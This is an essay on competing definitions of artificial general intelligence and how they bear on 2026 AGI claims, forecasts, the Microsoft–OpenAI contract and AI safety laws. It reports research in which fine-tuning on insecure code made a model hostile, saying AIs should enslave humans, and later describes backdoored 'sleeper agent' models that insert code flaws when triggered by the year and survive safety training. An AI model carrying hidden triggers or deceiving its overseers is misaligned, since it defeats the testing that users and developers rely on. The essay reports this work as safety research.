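Language models provide a better answer to Yudkowsky because they have learned from a huge amount of human writing, which shows how people respond to kindness, insults and bad company, so teaching may affect them in human-like ways. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about character from the first set of examples but not from the second, much as a person might.

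This experiment offers evidence for both sides. It suggests that the moral context of a lesson can affect how a machine responds to it. But nobody designed that response, and it surprised the researchers, which is just what Yudkowsky would worry about.

Early experience may matter for models as well. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues found in 2023 that labelling desirable and undesirable text throughout a model's training reduced bad output more than training on everything first and correcting the model afterwards. Using material meant for children does not guarantee harmless output. Choshen and colleagues report that models trained on the BabyLM texts could produce hate speech, and that the collection was more toxic than the text used for some larger models. The organizers cleaned up the collection for 2026.

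Comparing AI to a child can also make it unclear who is responsible for it. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, suggests that the engineers who train a model are like its early parents, while users are more like neighbours, who influence a child but don't have a parent's responsibility. The review criticises the book for sounding like an absent father who blames the neighbourhood for how his son turned out. Developers also have far more control than any parent, since they choose the model's design as well as its training, and can start again if they don't like the result.

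## What each definition says of people and of present AI systems

Even if a developer raised a machine as a good parent raises a child, whether the result was an AGI would depend on the definition. One way to compare definitions is to apply them all to the same few cases, including people. A definition that excludes most people doesn't describe the general intelligence that people have.

### Six definitions applied to five cases

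"Performance" means doing about as well as a typical adult across a wide range of intellectual tasks. "Economic output" means outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's Charter. "Psychometric profile" means full marks in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues test. "Learning efficiency" means being able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is ARC Prize's definition of AGI. The last two columns show only whether each case has a physical body and whether it grew up among people who taught it.

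The educated adult is a history teacher. The adult who never went to school has farmed all her life and can't read. The alien has tentacles and no hearing, grew up alone from a spore, and after a week's reading can do any human desk job better than we can. The lookup table is Block's machine, which finds its replies in a list of every sensible hour-long typed conversation. The AI system is a language model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, with its usual tools. Each definition is applied without the word "artificial", which would rule out the people. A question mark means the answer is a guess because direct evidence is missing.

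| Case | Performance | Economic output | Psychometric profile | Learning efficiency | Body | Upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated adult | Yes | No | No (?) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult who never went to school | Depends on the tasks (?) | No | No | Yes (?) | Yes | Yes |
| Alien scientist | Yes | Yes, if desk work is most of the economy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lookup table | Yes, in typed conversation | Not at this size | Not at this size | No | No | No |
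| Leading AI system, late 2026 | Yes (?) | Undecided (?) | No (?) | Undecided (?) | No | No |

The teacher fails the economic test because she would have to be better than plumbers at plumbing and surgeons at surgery, a standard no one has ever met alone. The Charter's definition uses the plural "systems" and makes more sense as a standard for a workforce than for a single mind. She probably fails the psychometric test too, since a teacher who has forgotten her calculus loses points in mathematics. Scores from a sample of real adults would settle whether people like her fail it.

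The farmer certainly fails it, because reading, writing and mathematics make up 20 of the 100 points. Yet she runs a farm, settles quarrels and plans for bad years, and most people would call her generally intelligent. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, argues that such tests are snapshots of a culture's values and conditions. Teenagers now pass calculus, which people a few centuries ago could not have done, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. The farmer's result in the performance column therefore depends on who sets the tasks. She would fail a typed exam, but she might beat the teacher if the examiner asked the questions aloud and included bargaining and judging soil. ARC Prize's games should suit her better, since they require only basic ideas about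 objects and space, although someone who had never used a screen might waste a lot of moves.

She does have an upbringing, because her parents taught her. Anyone who thinks an AGI needs a human-like education can't sensibly mean school.

The alien fails the psychometric test because it can't hear and so loses the points for auditory processing. It fails the upbringing test because nobody raised it. Both results look like faults in the definitions, since the alien does our science better than we do.

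Block's table meets the performance definition if the tasks fit into an hour of typing, which is the standard objection to definitions of this kind. It fails the economic and psychometric tests only because it is too small, since a bigger table could hold replies for months of work, and for sounds and pictures. Under Chollet's formula, a table of any size scores zero. But a table that listed the right move for every possible game would score 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, because their scoring counts only actions.

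A current AI system can act on a computer and see the results, but it has no physical body, and its training wasn't much like a childhood. It probably fails the psychometric test, because its weights stay fixed during use and Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept notes as a substitute for memory. Perfect scores on one family of games don't settle the learning column, because that definition covers any skill a human can acquire. The arguments in September 2026 were about the performance and economic columns.

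### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Astra works directly inside other software. In a demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

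Brockman hedged his claim that AGI has arrived. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He said he personally thought "we're there", but The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves. Before the release, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is partly a prediction about how people will use the term.

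Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put it more bluntly on the Sunday, posting that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI had trained Astra there on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026). He did, which is a good reason to check the claim but not evidence that it is false.

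Huang's earlier statements about AGI are a better reason for doubt. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI", in a conversation about whether an AI could run a billion-dollar company. Lockwood quotes his qualification, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever", so an app that made a fortune and then collapsed would have been enough to support his claim. On an earnings call shortly before Astra came out, he called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

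A week after the release, the AGI Society, a research society for the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed from the imitation game onwards. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, both tests of AI agents.

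These scores show a wide range of abilities, but filling in the performance column also requires results from ordinary adults on the same tasks. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society used evidence from earlier GPT models instead of Astra. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design.

AGI Society also warned against giving Astra credit for other systems' work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it. If "AGI" is a property of one system, only the stronger model gets credit for the discovery. The Charter uses the plural "systems", which would let OpenAI count both models.

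### What the critics said

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive. He had spent nearly a decade campaigning for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and was delighted that Astra seemed to do so in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But he didn't accept success there as proof of AGI. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

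Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that people could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra couldn't. He is probably right about the trivial things, but matching all human capabilities is too strict a standard for AGI, because no human being has all of them.

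Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what tasks, and with which tools. In her view, nobody can say that Astra is an AGI without a stable definition. By the same reasoning, anyone who denies that it is one would also need to specify what they mean by the term.

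### Office work and famous conjectures

OpenAI's demonstration showed Astra doing what looked like office work, but not how reliably it does such work. Axios noted that it was unclear whether Astra could handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. Astra's scores on the two agent tests were also well below perfect.

Even people who accept that AGI is here see gaps. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the business consultancy Forrester, says that today's models don't negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague does. Astra also lost what it learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games when each run ended.

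These gaps would matter in many jobs, but nobody here measured how much of the economy's work an AI system could do, so the economic cell stays undecided. The gaps matter less for the performance column, which compares AI systems with a typical adult, who would also fail at a lot of professional work.

In mathematics, by contrast, AI has outdone the best people. Axios reports that Astra helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Other systems have done more, most famously the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but also the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced in September.

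Chen and colleagues reserved their highest level of evidence for revolutionary discoveries, and there is a strong case that these proofs qualify. A person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could surely learn to keep track of a colleague's preferences. We can't assume the same of a machine, which is why definitions that require every ability now give such different answers from those that add up achievements.

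### General since the first chatbots?

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived with the language models of the time, which could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. On this view, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Developers trained these models only to predict the next word, but doing that well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it has the means to take on everything else.

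One objection is that language is a separate faculty in people, since brain damage can take away someone's speech but leave them able to play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in language models, so the human evidence doesn't apply to them.

The best reply is that a system can accept any question without being able to deal with it, as a fortune-telling toy does. To count as covering a subject, a system has to reach some minimum level in it, so generality and level aren't fully independent. Early language models also lacked whole kinds of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at zero for both on-the-spot reasoning and storing new memories.

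Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can still say that a five-year-old is generally intelligent at a low level, and that GPT-4 was too. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI gave them some support by rating ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", the level of an unskilled person. If the term requires only that, they were right in 2023, but most people waiting for AGI have something more capable in mind.

Other critics ask instead for efficient learning or creativity. Joscha Bach, a researcher who took up the term early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the whole internet. Goertzel said that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. He was talking about Astra, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the same criticism harder to apply to AI in general.

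### One claim under several definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested how far the verdict on a single claim depends on the definition of AGI. The claim, reconstructed from a common argument rather than quoted, was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

The DAF-AGI method sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria, including whether the definition leads to a usable test and whether it specifies which people to use for comparison. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict and who may change the rules.

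Present AI systems can count as AGI under a performance definition if the chosen tasks are broad enough. Whether they meet an economic definition is undecided, because nobody has shown that AI can replace workers across the economy. They don't meet the psychometric definition, because the models of 2025 had serious gaps in memory, or the learning definition, because that year's competition entries did badly on ARC-AGI-2. *Levels of AGI* rated the systems it assessed as "Emerging". Some writers deny that the term AGI has one proper meaning, so they give no verdict.

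Aguilera Briones's most useful observation is that the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a demanding standard, but the claim relies on an easy one. Beating such an adult at many tasks is much less demanding than matching them in every domain.

The scores themselves deserve less weight. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, worded the claim and did all the scoring, and concedes that independent raters might not agree. The wording partly determines the result, because a claim about "many" tasks can't satisfy a definition that requires all of them. The performance definition also scores low partly because the version tested doesn't specify the tasks or the humans, whereas Burnell and colleagues specify both. The evidence is already dated, since AI systems now do well on ARC-AGI-2.

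### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

More evidence would settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could test how robust Astra's world models are by giving it messy work in which the rules change. They could also run Burnell and colleagues' full set of tests on a current system and a sample of adults, which would replace the question mark in the performance column with an answer. A months-long trial of AI systems in a few hundred ordinary jobs would provide much of the evidence needed for the economic column.

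No experiment will settle whether a file of notes counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that he regards it as a detail whether a system remembers through its weights or a scratchpad, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such aids contortions. Both sides could watch the same model look up the same name and still disagree. Experiments also cannot settle whether the standard should be a typical adult or an expert, or answer Johnson's question of why economic value should set the threshold at all.

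Some disputes are partly about facts and partly about what the word "intelligence" means. Nobody denies Bach's point that language models read far more than people do, but people disagree about whether this counts against the models' intelligence. Asking what result would change the other person's mind is a quick way to tell which kind of dispute it is. If no result would, the dispute is probably about the word.

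### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. The charge is fair if sceptics change the definition of AGI after seeing the result, but not if a test turns out to be a poor sign of general intelligence, as chess did.

Forrester makes the charge against Marcus by name. Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but when he answered Huang, he pointed to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and learning almost any new video game within hours, but also writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. In their view, an AI that did eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

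The simplest version of the charge against Marcus is false, because he and Brundage took their criteria from essays he had already published and agreed on the bet long before Astra existed. But Forrester is right that some of the tasks go far beyond ordinary human intelligence. The history teacher would fail several of them. Marcus used the much harder of his two standards, though nobody has shown that Astra meets the easier one either.

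Forrester's own standard has the opposite problem. A system reaches the first stage, "competent AGI", if it works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which leaves out the generality that the "G" stands for. Forrester published the standard in August 2025, so the consultancy didn't adjust it to fit Astra.

Astral Codex Ten made an older version of the charge, pointing out that later GPT models had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that the models got more examples right but still had the same underlying problem. He may have been right, and looking for new failures is a reasonable way to check. But the old failures were his evidence for that problem, so he should have become less confident as they disappeared. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (December 2025), he argued that language models weren't delivering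 the revolution that developers had promised and probably never would. Astra is some evidence against that prediction, but OpenAI hasn't described its architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much it differs from the models he had in mind.

ARC Prize fares better here. It has replaced its test several times, but it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

Enthusiasts have also changed the definition of AGI, usually to make it easier to meet. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The definitions then covered roughly the work that a person can do at a computer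 with an internet connection. There are good reasons to leave physical tasks out of a definition of intelligence, but the difficulty of building robots to do them is not one of them.

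## What depends on the definition in forecasts, contracts and safety rules

Leaving physical tasks out of the definition of AGI also brings its expected date forward. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and another on when the first general one will, which must be able to assemble a model car. Around the middle of 2026, the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one.

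### Definitions and dates

The easier question requires roughly what a college graduate can do without trouble. The Decoder's examples are answering the maths section of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), also requires high marks on expert exam questions and programming problems. The prediction market Manifold, which copied the criteria, also lists a two-hour Turing test in which the judges do their best to identify the machine. This test requires the machine to seem human, so a machine could fail it by answering too well.

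So the robot's car doesn't account for the whole three-year gap between the dates, though it probably accounts for much of it, because language models already do well on exams and programming. The gap is also shrinking. In October 2025 the medians were August 2027 and October 2033. The median for the harder question is now about three years earlier, while the median for the easier one has hardly changed.

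A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 produced a much larger gap. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every job. Both questions came with the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the second estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and the two dates should be close.

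The order of the questions may have contributed. Researchers asked about jobs had first considered particular occupations, including which would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about surgeons may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in the abstract. In a single year, the median date for tasks had also moved 13 years earlier and the median for jobs 48 years earlier, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

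The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey that asked only about office work. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (three quarters of 80%), so the chance reaches 50% around 2057.

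The question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the forecasts include the time it takes to persuade them. The definition also caps a system's cost at five times that of human labour. A system could therefore come to qualify as AGI because chips got cheaper, with no change in its abilities.

Shane Legg, who gave AGI its name, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can do the mental tasks most people can do, while full AGI can also achieve feats such as new scientific theories. Before calling a system minimal AGI, Legg would want it to pass tests of all the typical tasks, and then for teams with full access to its workings to search for a weak point for months without finding one. Digg reports that in November 2026 he provisionally put the chance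 of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%.

| Who answered, and when | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, late 2023 | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2047 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | For any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | A system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" | 2050, if before 2100 |
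| Its superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | One system with the easy skills of "a typical college graduate" | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | "General robotic capabilities", exams, programming and a Turing test | November 2030 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | An agent for "the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform" | 65% before 2028 |

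Wording can't explain all of these differences. Demis Hassabis defines AGI broadly, as human-level cognition across a wide range of abilities, yet *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects it some twenty years earlier than the panel does. To isolate the effect of a definition, one has to compare the same people's forecasts under two definitions. Legg, for example, expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

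Recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too cautious. In December 2024, a newer round of the researchers' survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 28 years before that date. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, and that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. But he notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. This record is a stronger reason to bring forward the dates for definitions based on ability than for those based on jobs.

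### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For almost seven years, a definition of AGI also had financial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 in return for licences to its technology. The licences covered only technology developed before AGI, because OpenAI regarded AGI as too important for one company to own.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman later made the contract public. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the contract used the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work", but applied it to a single "system". This would have made it harder for OpenAI to count several models together to meet that standard.

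VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. OpenAI could therefore make the decision that returned its technology to it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Aguilera Briones compares definitions of this kind to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be sound but needs an outside check.

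OpenAI and Microsoft also tried defining AGI by profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report in The Information that, under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes this as a second trigger alongside the original.

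A profit threshold is easier to apply than a test based on "most economically valuable work", because accountants can estimate profits but nobody has a list of such work. However, profit is a poor sign of intelligence, especially when companies compete. If five companies each built a machine that could do any job, they might undercut one another until none could earn $100 billion from it, and none would have an AGI by this standard.

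In October 2025 the companies gave outsiders part of the decision and reduced what depended on it. In April 2026 they replaced the remaining triggers with dates.

| Agreement | Who decides that AGI exists | What changes for Microsoft when it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | It gets no licence to the AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | It loses its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods, but keeps a licence to models and products through 2032 |
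| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing. The licence, no longer exclusive, runs through 2032 and the revenue share through 2030 |

OpenAI (2025) announced the panel without saying which definition it would apply, and a joint statement in February 2026 said only that the contractual definition was unchanged. Small changes in wording could have greatly affected the panel's decision. Fortune summarized OpenAI's standard as performing most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks at least as well as a human. The word "cognitive" isn't in the Charter, and adding it would have meant that a machine could meet the standard without being able to cook, nurse or build.

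The October agreement was more precise about computing power. It allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself, but limited how much computing power it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology. The companies set this limit as a number of computations because they wanted one that both could check.

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI (2026) says that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies. According to Huxiu, when a reporter later asked Greg Brockman whether "Welcome to the AGI era" was a formal declaration, he replied that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept. If he had made a formal declaration under the October terms, a panel would have had to rule on GPT-6 Astra, and a share of OpenAI's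 revenue would have depended on whether notes count as memory.

### What laws measure

Lawmakers writing rules for powerful AI have mostly avoided the term "artificial general intelligence". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates "general-purpose" models. To count as one, a model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Act doesn't measure competence against human performance. Under this definition, as on Agüera y Arcas's view, language models qualified as general years before anyone at OpenAI spoke of an AGI era.

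The Act puts stricter duties on models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate that number by multiplying a model's weights by its training tokens and then by six. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, this gives

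6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so the same model is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, but the revenue threshold spares small companies a burden that large ones can bear.

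A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and checking the calculation doesn't require a theory of intelligence. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Better methods get more out of the same number of operations, and a small model trained on a large one's answers can gain much of the large model's skill. The European law allows for this by letting a developer argue that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous, and letting the European Commission add models below it.

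SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risks it is meant to guard against as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The incident might involve a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, escapes its developer's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This last description compares only the act with human conduct, so a program that empties bank accounts meets it whether or not the program has anything like a human mind.

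American law has used a human-likeness condition before. A defence act of 2018 gave several alternative definitions of artificial intelligence, one of which was a system "designed to think or act like a human". Read literally, that definition covers a chatbot designed to talk like a person but excludes a program that finds targets by a method unlike a human's, though the other definitions would cover that program. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress passed two years later, refers to machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and doesn't require them to resemble humans. Congress included AGI in the defence act for 2026, which set up a Pentagon committee to study where advanced AI is heading, but a vague definition is less of a problem for a committee's study than for a rule that a court has to enforce.

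### What OpenAI's safety thresholds measure

OpenAI's mission is about AGI, but its safety thresholds are based on specific abilities. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical ability if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model at that level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the higher "Critical" level also needs them during development.

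A model shows one sign of the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A system could do this and still be very bad at social tasks such as settling a quarrel between neighbours.

This ability deserves particular attention because it could bring the others sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked for the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in two years. Experts in AI forecasting said 20% and superforecasters said 8%. The report also notes that real research has bottlenecks, such as unclear goals and long waits for results. Even 8% seems high enough to justify a threshold, and a regulator who waited for agreement that the system was an AGI might act only after the acceleration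 had begun.

### Danger without resemblance

The argument for leaving human-likeness out of safety triggers starts from their purpose, which is to make people take precautions before a system can do serious harm. Whether a system can do such harm depends on its abilities and what it has access to. It can have the relevant abilities without a human form or upbringing, so a trigger that required either would miss some dangerous systems.

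A case from 2022 supports the claim about abilities. Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked at a small drug company whose software designed molecules and penalized those likely to be poisonous. As an experiment, they made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be more toxic. Making such a substance is a separate and difficult step, but the software could design them even though it wasn't human-like and couldn't hold a conversation or learn a card game.

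This example also counts against the two laws. Neither depends on human-likeness, but they cover only models built for a broad range of tasks, so a specialized chemistry program would fall outside them however dangerous it was. Regulating general systems is reasonable, since nobody can list in advance everything they might do, but generality can't be the only criterion.

Human-likeness conditions would also be easy to evade. If a law applied only to systems that keep learning over their whole lives, a company could avoid it by fixing its model's weights and giving the model a file of notes, though the model might be no safer. A law that applied only to systems with bodies would be worse, because it would exempt a program that shuts down a power station over the internet.

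Aguilera Briones accepts that research on risk can go ahead without the label "AGI", but argues that legal triggers that use the term need an agreed definition and a public body with the authority to revise it. That seems right, and it is another reason to avoid the term in triggers where possible. Disputes between a regulator and a company would then be about whether a model helps people make pathogens, which they can test, rather than whether it is truly general.

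### Why form and training still matter

Knowing what a system can do isn't enough to predict what it will do. Two people with keys to the same bank vault pose different risks if one is a thief. We use our experience of other people to predict what a person will do, but an examiner assessing an unfamiliar machine may need to know how it works and how its developers trained it.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed why in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An examiner who ran every test with the year set to 2023 would have seen only secure code, while someone who knew the training history would have known what to look for. Other Anthropic researchers found that a simple detector applied to the models' internal activity predicted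 very reliably when they were about to misbehave. They warned that a fault that arose by itself might be harder to find than this one, which had been planted on purpose.

Form also affects which safeguards will work. We restrain people partly by threatening them with prison or disgrace, and that works because people dislike confinement and care what others think. A machine might imitate these feelings in conversation without their affecting what it does. Unlike a person, a model can also be copied. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a faulty model, every copy has the same fault, so having one copy check another's work is less useful than having a person check a colleague's.

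These are reasons to ask how human-like a system is, but only after the rule has been triggered. A town can require a licence for any animal able to kill a person, whether or not it is a mammal, but the inspector who checks the cage still needs to know whether it holds a tiger or a cobra. The European law already works roughly like this. Generality and computing power determine which models it covers, and their developers must then document the architecture, training methods and data.
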